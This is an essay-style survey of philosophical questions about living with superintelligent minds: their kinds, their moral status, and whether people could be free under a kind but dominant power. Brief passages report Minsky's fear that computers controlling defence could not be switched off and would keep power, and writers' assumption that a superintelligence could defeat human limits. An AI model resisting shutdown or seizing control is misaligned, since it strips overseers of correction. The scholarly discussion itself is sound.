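# How humans would relate to minds far greater than their own

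## What a far greater mind would be, and what evidence there is about living with one

A greater mind is one that vastly exceeds every human being in nearly all kinds of thinking. It might be a machine, an inhabitant of another planet, a remote descendant of present-day people, or a spirit like those described by religions. Nobody has met one, at least in a way that others could check, but philosophers, poets and computer scientists have asked what it would mean for people to share a world with such minds. Their existence might be a moral problem for humans, a problem for human knowledge, both, or no problem at all.

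Recent writers mostly discuss such minds under the name "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual meaning in a 2014 book. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition of it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Because the definition covers only performance, a superintelligence need not be conscious, want anything, wish anyone well or hold any power. People can disagree about how much better than humans counts as "greatly", but "virtually all domains" excludes a machine that is brilliant at only one thing.

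As of October 2026, AI systems meet the definition in some domains. Programs beat every human player at chess and Go, and language models produce text and code faster than any person can. Nobody has shown a system that greatly exceeds people across virtually all domains.

### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could be superior. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, points out that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. A human mind running a thousand times faster than normal would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours, and a visitor's ten-second remark would seem to it to last nearly three hours.

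A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. In *Collective superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leo and Pablo give Bostrom's threshold, which is that the group must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Present-day science therefore does not qualify, although it far outperforms any single scientist. A research community ten thousand times as large and better organised might qualify. Such a group would do best at work that can be split into parts, such as testing many possible drugs at once, and would gain less where each step depends on the one before.

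The remaining kind of superiority is quality. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual example is the human advantage over other animals. A dog's mind running a thousand times faster presumably still couldn't follow a geometry proof. Bostrom argues that the human advantage is not just a collective one that comes from living in large societies, because even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills well beyond those of other clever animals.

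Some readers doubt that quality is a separate kind. One argument, from a discussion on the forum LessWrong headed *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, is that a person with enough paper and time can carry out every step of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that can (as far as anyone knows) compute whatever is computable. A mind of higher quality could then solve no computable problem that a person could not also solve, so its advantage looks like speed again. The physicist David Deutsch likewise denies that minds can differ in kind. The distinction still matters in practice, because no person will ever finish a calculation that would take them a million years.

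### A moral problem and an epistemic one

The moral problem is what people and a greater mind would owe each other, and whether its interests would count for more than theirs. It also includes whether people could still be free in its presence, and whether their work and friendships would lose value once something else could do everything better.

The epistemic problem is that a greater mind might have reasons no human could follow, and people would then have to decide when to take its word.

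These problems can occur separately. If astronomers picked up messages from a greater mind too far away to help or harm anyone, and the messages contained claims about physics that nobody could test, people would face only the epistemic problem, with very little at stake in their relationship with the sender. If a greater mind instead ran human affairs kindly and explained each decision in terms anyone could understand, little of the epistemic problem would remain, but Sparrow would still call its subjects unfree because it could overrule them whenever it liked.

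In most realistic cases the problems would occur together. People deciding whether to give a task to a greater mind would first have to judge its intentions, and much of their evidence would come from the mind itself.

How people could relate to a greater mind also depends on the way in which it is superior. Someone could in principle read a speed superintelligence's reasoning line by line, although a year's worth of thought produced overnight would take about a year to check. With a collective superintelligence, it may be unclear whether there is any single party to trust or owe anything to. A mind superior in quality is the hardest to understand, because more reading time might not help.

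### From Newton's ape to Minsky's pets

The best-known early statement of the comparison is in *An Essay on Man*, Alexander Pope's poem of the early 1730s. Pope writes that superior beings recently watched a man work out how nature runs, marvelled at such understanding in an earthly creature, and "shew'd a NEWTON as we shew an Ape". They do Newton no harm and even admire him, but they rank him as we rank an ape. In lines that Today in Science History reprints in its *Alexander Pope Quotations*, Pope also places mankind on an "isthmus of a middle state", unsure whether to think itself a god or a beast.

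Kant used Pope's verses about Newton in *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) and added an argument for them. He reasoned that human thinking depends on the matter of the body, and that coarse matter makes it sluggish. Creatures farther from the sun must be made of lighter and finer matter, he argued, because otherwise the sun's weaker influence could not set their bodies in motion. Intelligence should therefore rise from Mercury outwards to Saturn, with human beings near the middle. Kant thought this close to a demonstrated certainty. He also cited Jupiter's ten-hour day as support. Five hours of daylight would hardly give a human being time to dress, eat and do any work, so he concluded that Jupiter's inhabitants must live and think faster. In Bostrom's terms, Kant thought them superior in speed as well as quality.

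Kant's science is worthless now, but two of his remarks still bear on the question. He said that the thought of such beings makes people jealous and discouraged, and that thinking of the less intelligent inhabitants of Venus and Mercury calms them again. The beings he imagined on Jupiter never visit Earth or rule it, so the comparison alone causes the distress. He also expected greater insight to bring greater goodness, because clear ideas would outweigh the pull of the senses. He wondered whether the inhabitants of the outer planets might be too wise to sin, but left that question to people more willing to speculate about what nobody can prove. Bostrom's definition doesn't support either idea about goodness.

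By 1970, discussion of superior beings had turned to computers. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot in California, reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. He expected its powers to be "incalculable" some months later. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked expected it to take fifteen years. Both dates passed without such a machine.

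Minsky worried that nobody could safely switch off computers that ran an economy or a nuclear defence. Once in control, they might never give it back, and people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." His colleagues also worried that, even without a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than man would deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth", a concern close to Pope's. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told Darrach that if people and machines ever came into conflict, his loyalty would be to intelligent life, in whatever medium it arose.

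Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cheerful. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and pictured a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* headlined the line as a warning about superintelligent AI, which is hard to reconcile with the interview, where Shannon also said, about chess computers, that he was "rooting for machines". He doubted that machines would take over, according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a 1989 interview. Minsky had made a similar animal comparison, but he was thinking about who would hold power, while Shannon was thinking about companionship.

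### Whether minds belong on one scale

All of these writers rank minds from lower to higher, and some critics think this is a mistake. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to describing AI as "superhuman". She writes that the systems of the time had no consciousness, could not feel pain, joy or love, and had no sense of their place in the world. At a conference in 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. In her view, surpassing people in speed or accuracy does not make a system more than human, and she thinks that confusing the two teaches people to undervalue their own agency.

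Kant's book unintentionally lends some support to her suspicion of ladders. As his example of a lowly human being who would pass for a Newton on the inner planets, he chose "a Greenlander or a Hottentot" (the second word is a now offensive name for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa). He had moved from ranking minds to ranking peoples without giving any argument for it.

Even so, most questions about greater minds do not depend on ranking minds on a single scale. A machine that felt nothing but planned, persuaded and made discoveries far better than any person could still get its way against human opposition, and people would still have to decide whether to believe it. An advantage in some capacities is enough to raise questions of power and trust, and Bostrom's definition is about capacities. Vallor accepts much of this. She agrees that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and defence is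 dangerous and urgently needs governing, and objects only to the idea that one has to call it superhuman to say so.

Vallor's objection is stronger when it concerns worth. The fact that one mind thinks better than another does not by itself show that it matters more, or that the lesser mind's life is worth less. Either conclusion needs a further argument about what makes a being matter, and the capacities Vallor lists, such as feeling and empathy, are among the obvious candidates.

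### Why the evidence is indirect

Kant had become more cautious by the time of his *Anthropology* (1798). He wrote there that settling the character of the human species would require comparing it with another rational species, but that "experience has not offered us a comparison between two species of rational beings", a passage Clark discusses in *Kant's Aliens*. No species has appeared since then whose reasoning matches that of humans, let alone vastly exceeds it. Claims about what living with a greater mind would be like therefore rest on philosophical argument or on evidence from stand-ins, which are relations between unequal minds that people can observe.

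Stand-ins are better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely. A contented dog proves that a creature can do well under the care of a mind whose reasons it cannot follow, but not that most such creatures do, or that a human would.

The most obvious comparison is with animals under human control. Bostrom (2009) notes in *Superintelligence* that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are unremarkable, so here a wide gap in general intelligence has already become a wide gap in power. The comparison is limited because animals can't think about the arrangement as a whole, argue over its terms or agree to them.

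Religious believers have long lived in what they take to be a relationship with an unlimited mind, and they have thought hard about trust, obedience and their own smallness. Their experience is an imperfect guide to living with a far greater mind, because an outsider can observe only the believers in that relationship. Believers also commonly take God to be perfectly good, which we can't assume of greater minds in general.

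Another source of evidence is people whom machines have surpassed in a single field, such as chess players and, more recently, mathematicians. They can describe the experience, and researchers can compare their work before and after. But these machines are better than people in only one field, and so lack power over their lives. A program that beats a chess champion doesn't control where he lives or what he does the next morning.

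## Would a greater mind count for more than a human being?

Most people think that humans may use animals in ways in which nobody may use a person. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, gives the example of organ transplants. Most people believe, he writes, that it would be permissible to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save the life of an adult human. When someone asks what makes the difference, the usual answer mentions human mental powers, such as self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons. A greater mind could give the same answer about us. Its argument would run like this:

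1. Humans may sacrifice animals for human benefit.
2. What makes this permissible is that humans have much greater mental powers than animals.
3. A greater mind has much greater mental powers than humans.
4. Therefore a greater mind may sacrifice humans for its own benefit.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might be to us what we usually think we are to animals.

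Philosophers who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument fails. Some hold that moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests or will count for its own sake, depends on crossing a threshold. They accept that humans may use animals, but only because animals completely lack an ability that humans have. They say a greater mind could not use this reason to justify using us, since we have that ability. Others base moral status on having interests. They reject most of the permission in the first premise and deny that mental power gives anyone a higher rank. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts something close to the whole argument and concludes that people should avoid creating such minds.

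Most people do not apply the second premise consistently. McMahan points out that some human beings have mental capacities no higher than a chimpanzee's, and no potential to develop higher ones, yet no one suggests taking their organs. He thinks nobody has reconciled these beliefs. One could drop the appeal to mental powers and say that people are protected because they belong to the human species. A greater mind could not then claim anything from us merely because it thinks better. But if humans may favour their own kind simply because it is theirs, a greater mind could favour its own kind too.

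### One rank for everyone who can answer to reasons

Allen Buchanan defended the threshold view in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He was discussing people who might use technology to raise their abilities far above the normal human range, but his reasoning applies to any greater mind. Buchanan counts as persons those who can reason about what to do and take part in "practices of mutual accountability", in which they ask others to justify their conduct and justify their own in return. In his view, all persons have the same moral status, however well or badly they reason, so a greater mind would not count for more than a human being. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares this to a driving licence, which gives a superb driver and a mediocre one the same rights on the road.

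The threshold view explains why people count equally although some reason much better than others. It also connects a being's status with how others should treat it. If a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, and they may hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan finds it hard to see what further duty of similar importance could arise just because a being has more of this ability.

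David DeGrazia, another philosopher, doubts that the line is so firm. He imagines enhanced humans in the year 2145 who typically learn ten or twelve languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it, and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They would see ordinary humans as haphazard moral agents. DeGrazia argues that accountability already comes in degrees, since even a dog that has learned not to bite family friends is slightly accountable. People still place the dog below the line, and the enhanced humans might place ordinary people below a line of their own with about as much justification.

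Buchanan replied that DeGrazia had not said where the higher line would fall. If there is no line at all, every difference in the ability to reason brings a difference in status, even between one person and another, and hardly anyone accepts that. Buchanan also found the example of the dog unconvincing, with good reason. Unlike a dog that has learned not to bite, a person dealing with a greater mind could ask the reason for a rule or object that it is unfair, even if the greater mind found the objection naive.

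Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further than DeGrazia and argues that the threshold view commits its supporters to a higher status for radically enhanced beings. If full moral status is the highest there is, and the enhanced beings have more status than we do, then they have full status and ordinary people drop to the partial status animals now have. But Terrill defines post-persons as having a higher status than ordinary persons and assumes that they will exist, whereas Buchanan denies that such beings are possible. On Buchanan's view, nobody would drop to a lower status, because the arrival of better reasoners would not take away anyone else's ability to reason.

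### Equal status for every being that can feel

DeGrazia is inclined to give up ranks of moral status. On the interests view, which he defends tentatively, all beings that can feel have equal moral status, and how we should treat them depends on what they have at stake. One of his examples is a sinking lifeboat carrying four people and a dog, all of whom will drown unless one goes overboard. Nearly everyone agrees that it should be the dog. DeGrazia thinks we can explain this by the dog having less to lose by dying, without ranking the people higher.

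The interests view explains why cruelty to animals wrongs the animals themselves, and it does not give people with severe cognitive disabilities a lower status. But anyone who uses it to deny that greater minds outrank us also has to accept that we do not outrank cows, and DeGrazia concludes that people should harm animals far less than they do now.

The protection it offers against greater minds is also weaker than it first appears. Thomas Douglas points out that we can owe one being more than another even when their interests count equally, because one of them may have more interests, or stronger ones. Suppose a greater mind takes the dog's place in the lifeboat and, if saved, would live for ten thousand years, with projects and pleasures no human could have. It has far more to lose than any of the people, so the reasoning that sent the dog overboard would now send a person overboard instead.

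Douglas adds that our dislike of this kind of result is no evidence against it. People have an obvious interest in believing that nothing could have a stronger claim than theirs.

### Agar's argument for a higher rank

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar argues that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. For the sake of argument, he accepts Buchanan's idea that moral status depends on a threshold. But he distinguishes a strong threshold, beyond which no improvement raises moral status, from a weak one, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might.

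Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, and only a large improvement moves a student up. If personhood works like the intermediate class, the whole range of human ability could fit inside it. All humans would then be equals, as Buchanan says, but there could still be a class above them.

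Douglas likewise holds that a threshold at personhood leaves room for another above it, which is his main criticism of Buchanan's position. Neiders is less sure, and suspects that Agar may have replaced one kind of threshold with another merely by defining it differently. Whether more of an ability can change a being's status depends on the ability. Suppose that being a person means being able to have desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. It is hard to see how being better at this would turn someone into a different kind of being. A higher rank is possible only if there is either some ability that does change what kind of being someone is when they have much more of it, or some new ability that persons lack.

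Another puzzle is what a higher status would consist of. Buchanan regards persons as inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for the general good, and it is unclear how any status could be higher than that. Agar borrows an answer from McMahan, who argues that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that in an extreme emergency it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town. So there is some number of innocent people large enough that saving them would justify sacrificing one innocent person. If that number is ten thousand, a post-person would be someone whom it is wrong to sacrifice even to save ten thousand ordinary people.

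McMahan's proposal gives higher status a clear meaning but does not show that any being could have it. It also makes human protection less secure than the word "inviolable" suggests. If our protection is very strong but not absolute, the idea of inviolability does not rule out a being with stronger protection than ours.

Buchanan's hardest question is what a being with a higher moral status than ours would have to be like. Someone who could do enormous sums in their head would only be a cleverer person. He grants that failing to imagine a higher status doesn't make it impossible, but he remains unconvinced until someone describes one. Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to describe one. If post-persons get their status from a way of reasoning, then fully understanding that reasoning would mean being able to do it, at least slowly and with mistakes, and anyone who could do it would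 already be a post-person. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of proof in arithmetic. Many people can state the theorem, but only those who could reproduce the main steps of the proof really understand it.

This explains our silence about higher statuses without giving us any reason to believe in them, as Agar recognises. He therefore offers an argument from experience. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels of moral status:

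- Rocks have none.
- Sentient animals such as sheep count for something.
- Persons count for more than sheep.

Practical reasoning, unlike knowledge of English, seems to have no upper limit. The minds and objects we know fall into three levels, so Agar thinks there are probably more levels in the vast range above us. He compares his reasoning to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but says his case is stronger because it starts from three levels, while the search starts from the one planet known to have intelligent life.

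The three levels provide less support than Agar claims. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and on Buchanan's account a person differs from a sheep because a person can answer to reasons. Each step up depends on a new ability, so if the pattern continues, the next level would require another new ability, not just much more of an old one. And DeGrazia cannot use this evidence, because he does not accept that sheep and persons are on different levels.

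In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether there could be an ability that matters to moral status but that humans lack. Sea turtles can feel but cannot understand ethical norms, and they cannot conceive of what they lack. Humans might likewise lack some further property, which he calls Z, and be unable to conceive of it. Schwitzgebel admits that he can present Z only in the abstract. He thinks that people who base moral status on a single ability, such as the capacity for pleasure, can simply deny that Z would matter, but that people who already recognise several such abilities have no clear reason to think humans have them all.

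Agar thinks that if sincere beings with far greater powers of reasoning told us that they had a higher status, we should give their opinion more weight than our own. He compares this to his belief that 0.999… (with the nines going on for ever) equals 1, which he accepts because mathematicians say so, although it still seems absurd to him. The comparison weakens his case, because anyone who has learned some algebra can check the mathematicians' claim. If x is 0.999…, then 10x is 9.999…, so subtracting x leaves 9x equal to 9, and x is 1. By Agar's own account, nobody could give us a comparable proof about post-persons. Post-persons would also gain from our agreement, and their sincerity would not remove that problem, since many people have sincerely believed that their own group deserved to rank above others.

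### What a higher rank would permit

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as morality allows, but thinks this could still go badly for us. At present it may be right to sacrifice a few people to avert a disaster, but not to secure a benefit, however great. We may not, for example, perform lethal experiments on some people to cure others. The rule is looser for animals, and researchers perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar calls such chances to gain a great benefit "supreme opportunities". He expects them to arise much more often than emergencies, and thinks post-persons might be entitled to use us to pursue theirs.

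Whether it would be permissible to sacrifice persons to benefit post-persons depends on why we may not sacrifice one person to benefit others now. The reason might be that persons can reason about what to do, in which case they would keep their protection after post-persons arrived. Or it might be that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose that protection as soon as something ranked above them. Agar prefers the second explanation because, he argues, we generally allow sacrifices of lower beings for higher ones. We feed carrots to rabbits and use rhesus monkeys in medical research. But neither carrots nor monkeys can reason about what to do as persons can, so these examples fit both explanations and give no reason to prefer the second.

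Agar also doubts that ordinary people would receive much in return. Monkeys help researchers study Parkinson's disease, but nobody would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the resulting treatment. He concludes that post-persons would be "morally needy". Their needs would rightly come before ours once they existed, but nobody has a duty to create such needs. Ordinary people could complain about the decision to create post-persons, but not about later being justifiably sacrificed by them.

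Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but rejects this case against creating them. He points out that Agar's evidence comes from the actual world, in which people often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The proper comparison would be with a world in which people treated animals only in justified ways, and it is much less clear that animals there would be worse off than if people had never existed. The answer depends on how far morality requires those who impose a sacrifice to compensate for it, which Agar does not discuss.

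Douglas also argues that creating post-persons might be justified even if ordinary people lost overall. He imagines a world that has all the present kinds of sentient animals but no persons. A godlike observer can add persons, who will often have rich and fulfilling lives but will make life worse for the other animals. Douglas thinks it is far from clear that adding them would be wrong. If the value of our lives could outweigh the harm to other animals, the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh the harm to us. Elsewhere he argues that Buchanan's answer to such objections to enhancement fails. He answers instead that even if the arrival of higher beings left ordinary people with less protection from justified harm, the distribution of that protection across all beings need not become worse.

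The example of the observer will not persuade everyone, because it assumes that the goodness of a possible life is a reason to create it. Some philosophers think we have duties only to those who exist or will exist anyway. They can agree with Douglas that post-persons would have wonderful lives and still side with Agar. Douglas's remaining argument, that people who became post-persons would benefit from the change, does not apply to a greater mind that began as a machine.

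Buchanan points out that people can lose a privilege without being wronged. If post-persons did deserve more than we do, we might only lose an advantage we had no right to. He also suggests that giving up the top position might be worthwhile if those above us were much better morally, since they might solve many of our problems and limit their interference out of respect for our wish to run our own lives. All of this assumes that someone can still choose whether greater minds exist. If one arrived from another planet, Agar's advice would come too late, and the only remaining question would be what each side owed the other.

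### Gaining more without ranking higher

Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more well-being from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarians think we should produce as much total well-being as possible, so their view seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. The problem arises even if the monster has no higher moral status than anyone else, because each unit of its well-being counts exactly as much as a unit of anyone else's.

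In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish super-beneficiaries, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from super-patients, which have superhuman moral status. Suppose one dose of painkiller is left. It would relieve ten units of a human's pain, or thirty units of the pain of a super-beneficiary whose pain counts no more than ours. The super-beneficiary has three times the human's claim because it would benefit three times as much. A super-patient might have only ten units of pain to relieve, but if each unit counted three times as much as a human's, its claim would be as strong as the super-beneficiary's.

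This calculation gives the super-patient and the super-beneficiary equal claims, but the super-patient's claim depends on the disputed idea of a status above ours. The super-beneficiary's claim requires only equal status and a greater capacity to benefit. Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways a conscious machine might have that capacity. It might run so fast that it fitted thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one.

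They also give an evolutionary reason to think a machine might feel more intense pleasure than any human. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An engineer building a machine mind would not have to copy that pattern.

Another of their routes is mass reproduction, since copying a digital mind takes far less time than raising a child. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objects that this confuses one being outweighing us with many beings outweighing us together. A hundred people may have a stronger claim to a food shipment than one person, but none of the hundred matters more than that one person. Counting may also become difficult. Schwitzgebel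 imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a hundred copies at will and later merges some of them back together. There may be no definite answer to whether it should count as one person, a hundred, or something in between.

The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom consider a state that pays everyone a basic income. If it gave the same amount to every digital mind, and their numbers grew quickly, each share would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If it instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money would go to the minds cheapest to support. The state could avoid this by favouring humans or by limiting the reproduction of digital minds, but both policies conflict with principles that many people accept for humans.

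Their main practical suggestion concerns how to divide resources in a future made vastly richer by digital minds. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries while keeping 0.01 per cent for humans. To see what these shares could mean, suppose that super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources, and that total wealth is a million times what it is today. (Both numbers are only for illustration.)

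| Division of resources | Total well-being, as a share of the highest possible | Wealth of all humans, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.1% | 1,000,000 times |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | nothing |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 100 times |

Under the mixed division, a utilitarian loses one part in ten thousand, and humans as a group are still a hundred times as rich as they are now. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an ordinary human might find this at least 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything. They argue that, since people are unsure which moral theory is right, it makes sense to aim for an outcome that is nearly best by both standards.

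The figure of 90 per cent depends on how soon extra wealth stops improving human lives. If every tenfold increase in wealth is worth as much as the one before, humans in the example would get two tenfold increases out of a possible six, or only a third of the possible gain. Total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 40 before the mixed division gave humans 90 per cent of the possible gain. The 90 per cent figure is much more believable if human wants eventually run out, so that people who are already a hundred times richer have little left to gain.

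Shulman and Bostrom think finding an attractive division would be easier than stopping one side from trampling on the other later, when digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. A kind majority might keep the agreement, but humans would hold their share only as long as the majority chose. One idea is to design most of the new minds to want to protect the human share. That raises a moral problem, because people would object to engineering children to consent to an arrangement that favoured their parents.

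### Greater intelligence alone

Most of the beings in these arguments surpass us in more than intelligence. DeGrazia's enhanced humans are fairer and more strong-willed than we are, and super-beneficiaries gain more well-being from what they receive. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires none of these traits, which raises the question of whether a mind that surpassed us only in intelligence would count for more than we do.

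Suppose first that the greater mind feels nothing. On DeGrazia's interests view, it would then have no moral status, and a mouse would have a stronger claim to the last dose of painkiller. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think preferences are enough to give a mind interests, even without consciousness. But intelligence would matter little on their view too. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone could design a digital mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. However intelligent it was, that mind would already have what it wanted and would need nothing from us.

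If the greater mind could feel pain and pleasure, but no more strongly than a human can, its pain would matter as much as a similar human pain, however intelligent it was. On the interests view, intelligence could still matter indirectly, by giving the mind more plans and relationships to lose if it died. But a less intelligent being with as much to lose would have an equal claim, because the claim would rest on the value of the life that could be lost.

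On the threshold view, a greater mind that can answer to reasons is a person and our equal. If it cannot treat anyone's objection as a reason to change what it does, it lacks the ability on which Buchanan bases the status of persons, however well it plans. Agar's argument is the only one here that lets superior reasoning alone raise a being above persons, and it extrapolates from three levels in a way that DeGrazia and Buchanan can both resist.

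Intelligence can also give people a reason to save someone first without giving that person a higher status. Rescuers on a sinking ship might save a surgeon before the other passengers because she could then treat the injured. Their choice would not mean that her life was worth more than anyone else's, and the reason for it would disappear if nobody needed an operation. People would have the same kind of reason to protect a greater mind that could cure diseases or prevent wars. The reason would be very strong, but it would depend on the good that the mind could do for others.

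## Would people be free under a kind but far stronger power?

A greater mind that counts for no more than a human being and wishes people well might still be so strong that nobody could do anything about its decisions. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a relationship of this kind, with humans on the stronger side, in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 book on morals. He imagined creatures living among us that could reason but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and our kindness would be the only limit on what we did to them.

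If a greater mind arrived, humans would be in the position of the weak creatures Hume describes. On Hume's view, it ought to treat them gently, but nothing it did to them could be unjust. Buchanan would disagree, because humans can respond to reasons however little power they have.

### Does justice need rough equality of power?

By justice, Hume mostly meant rules about property and promises, and he thought these rules bind people only because they are useful. To support this, he described cases where the rules would be useless and argued that the obligations of justice would disappear. People wouldn't need property if nature gave them everything they wanted, and they wouldn't need to hold each other to promises if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, survivors might die if they respected each other's property. Hume thought the obligations would also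 disappear between us and the powerless creatures, because we would suffer "no inconvenience" from treating them however we liked.

But nobody needs the rules when everyone has plenty or everyone is generous. When one side is powerless, the rules are useless only to the strong, and the weak need them badly. Hume can ignore that need only by leaving the creatures out of society, on the ground that society "supposes a degree of equality". Yet *Hume on Resentment* points out that he describes our dealings with them in apparently social terms, such as command, obedience and possession.

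The main objection to Hume is that his theory withholds justice from those who most need it. His defenders usually reply that the virtue of humanity still protects the weak, so we can wrong them by being cruel even if we cannot treat them unjustly. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, finds this protection too weak. Humanity, as Hume describes it, makes people feel for any creature that can suffer, but they mostly act for those close to them, and he does not consider them vicious for doing no more. Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, also rejects the accounts of Hume, Thomas Hobbes and John Rawls because of whom they exclude.

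Unlike people, a greater mind might care about everyone equally and never tire of helping. But people would still have no right to its help and no say in what counted as help. According to the description of a 2011 talk on the podcast site Hubhopper, Hume's best reply to the standard objections leaves him open to the charge of "an odious form of paternalism".

Another danger is that if justice stops where one side becomes powerless, the stronger side has a motive to conclude that the other side is powerless. Limongi's *Asymmetries of power and frontiers of justice in Hume's philosophy* examines Hume's three examples: animals, the peoples of the Americas and women. Hume says that animals are plainly in the position of the powerless creatures he imagines. About the Americas, he says only that Europeans' superiority tempted them to imagine that the people there were in that position too, and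 that the Europeans then threw off justice and even humanity. Only the Europeans judged whether the gap in power was wide enough.

Hume can explain why many weak people have rights. A man in a coma cannot resist anyone, but nobody thinks a visitor may take his watch. He belongs to a society of rough equals who would resent the theft on his behalf, and they all benefit from a rule that protects him. This explanation fails for humanity as a whole, because if every human were powerless compared with a greater mind, that mind would have no one's resentment to fear. Most of us also think that stealing the watch wrongs the man himself, whether or not anyone else minds. If so, justice does not depend on equal power, and a greater mind would owe us justice, though Hume may still be right that we could not force it to be just.

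### Freedom as having no master

Roman writers did not count a slave as free just because his master was kind and let him do as he pleased. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom, known as republicanism, on this idea. In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University seminar, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it with a worse one, deceive you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things. They dominate you if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to, so the worker can say what she likes only because the employer permits it.

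Sparrow quotes an earlier definition by Pettit, which sets three conditions for domination:

- The stronger party has the capacity to interfere.
- It can do so on an arbitrary basis, meaning as it pleases, without having to follow the interests or opinions of those affected.
- The interference concerns certain choices that the weaker party is in a position to make.

The second condition allows people to be free under laws. A tax law interferes with everyone who pays the tax, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively challenge it when it does not serve their interests as they see them. In the third condition, Pettit is most concerned with the choices he calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, choosing one's company and managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection in these choices if they pass his "eyeball test", meaning they can look others in the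 eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

Whether people are dominated does not depend on how they feel. A slave is dominated even if he is too brave to fear anyone, and a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her. People can even be dominated without knowing it, although the stronger party must know that it has the power. So if a civilisation on another planet could easily take control of Earth but had never noticed us, everyone on Earth would become less free on the day it did, even if it then decided to leave us alone for ever.

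People who hold the theory of negative liberty, which Sparrow associates with Isaiah Berlin, will find that absurd. They think people are free as long as nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want, so a greater mind that left people alone would take away none of their freedom. Much of the disagreement about kind masters is about which of these theories to accept. The worker's case favours Pettit's theory, because she has a reason to watch what she says even if her employer never threatens her. It favours his theory less clearly if she has no chance of losing her job. Her only complaint would then be that she needs permission, and people disagree about how bad that is.

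### Why kindness, consultation and good motives are not enough

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent machines. Many researchers hope to make such machines friendly, so that they go on caring about people, but Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if the researchers succeeded. He considers three ways a friendly machine might avoid being a master.

A kind power might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but it would still be like a dictator who always acts for his subjects' good. Their freedom would end as soon as he changed his mind.

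A superintelligence might also ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow thinks this would be a real improvement, but not enough to make people free. A government must also be unable to go ahead if citizens remain unconvinced, and their ability to overthrow it is what ultimately stops it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so it could stop consulting people at any time.

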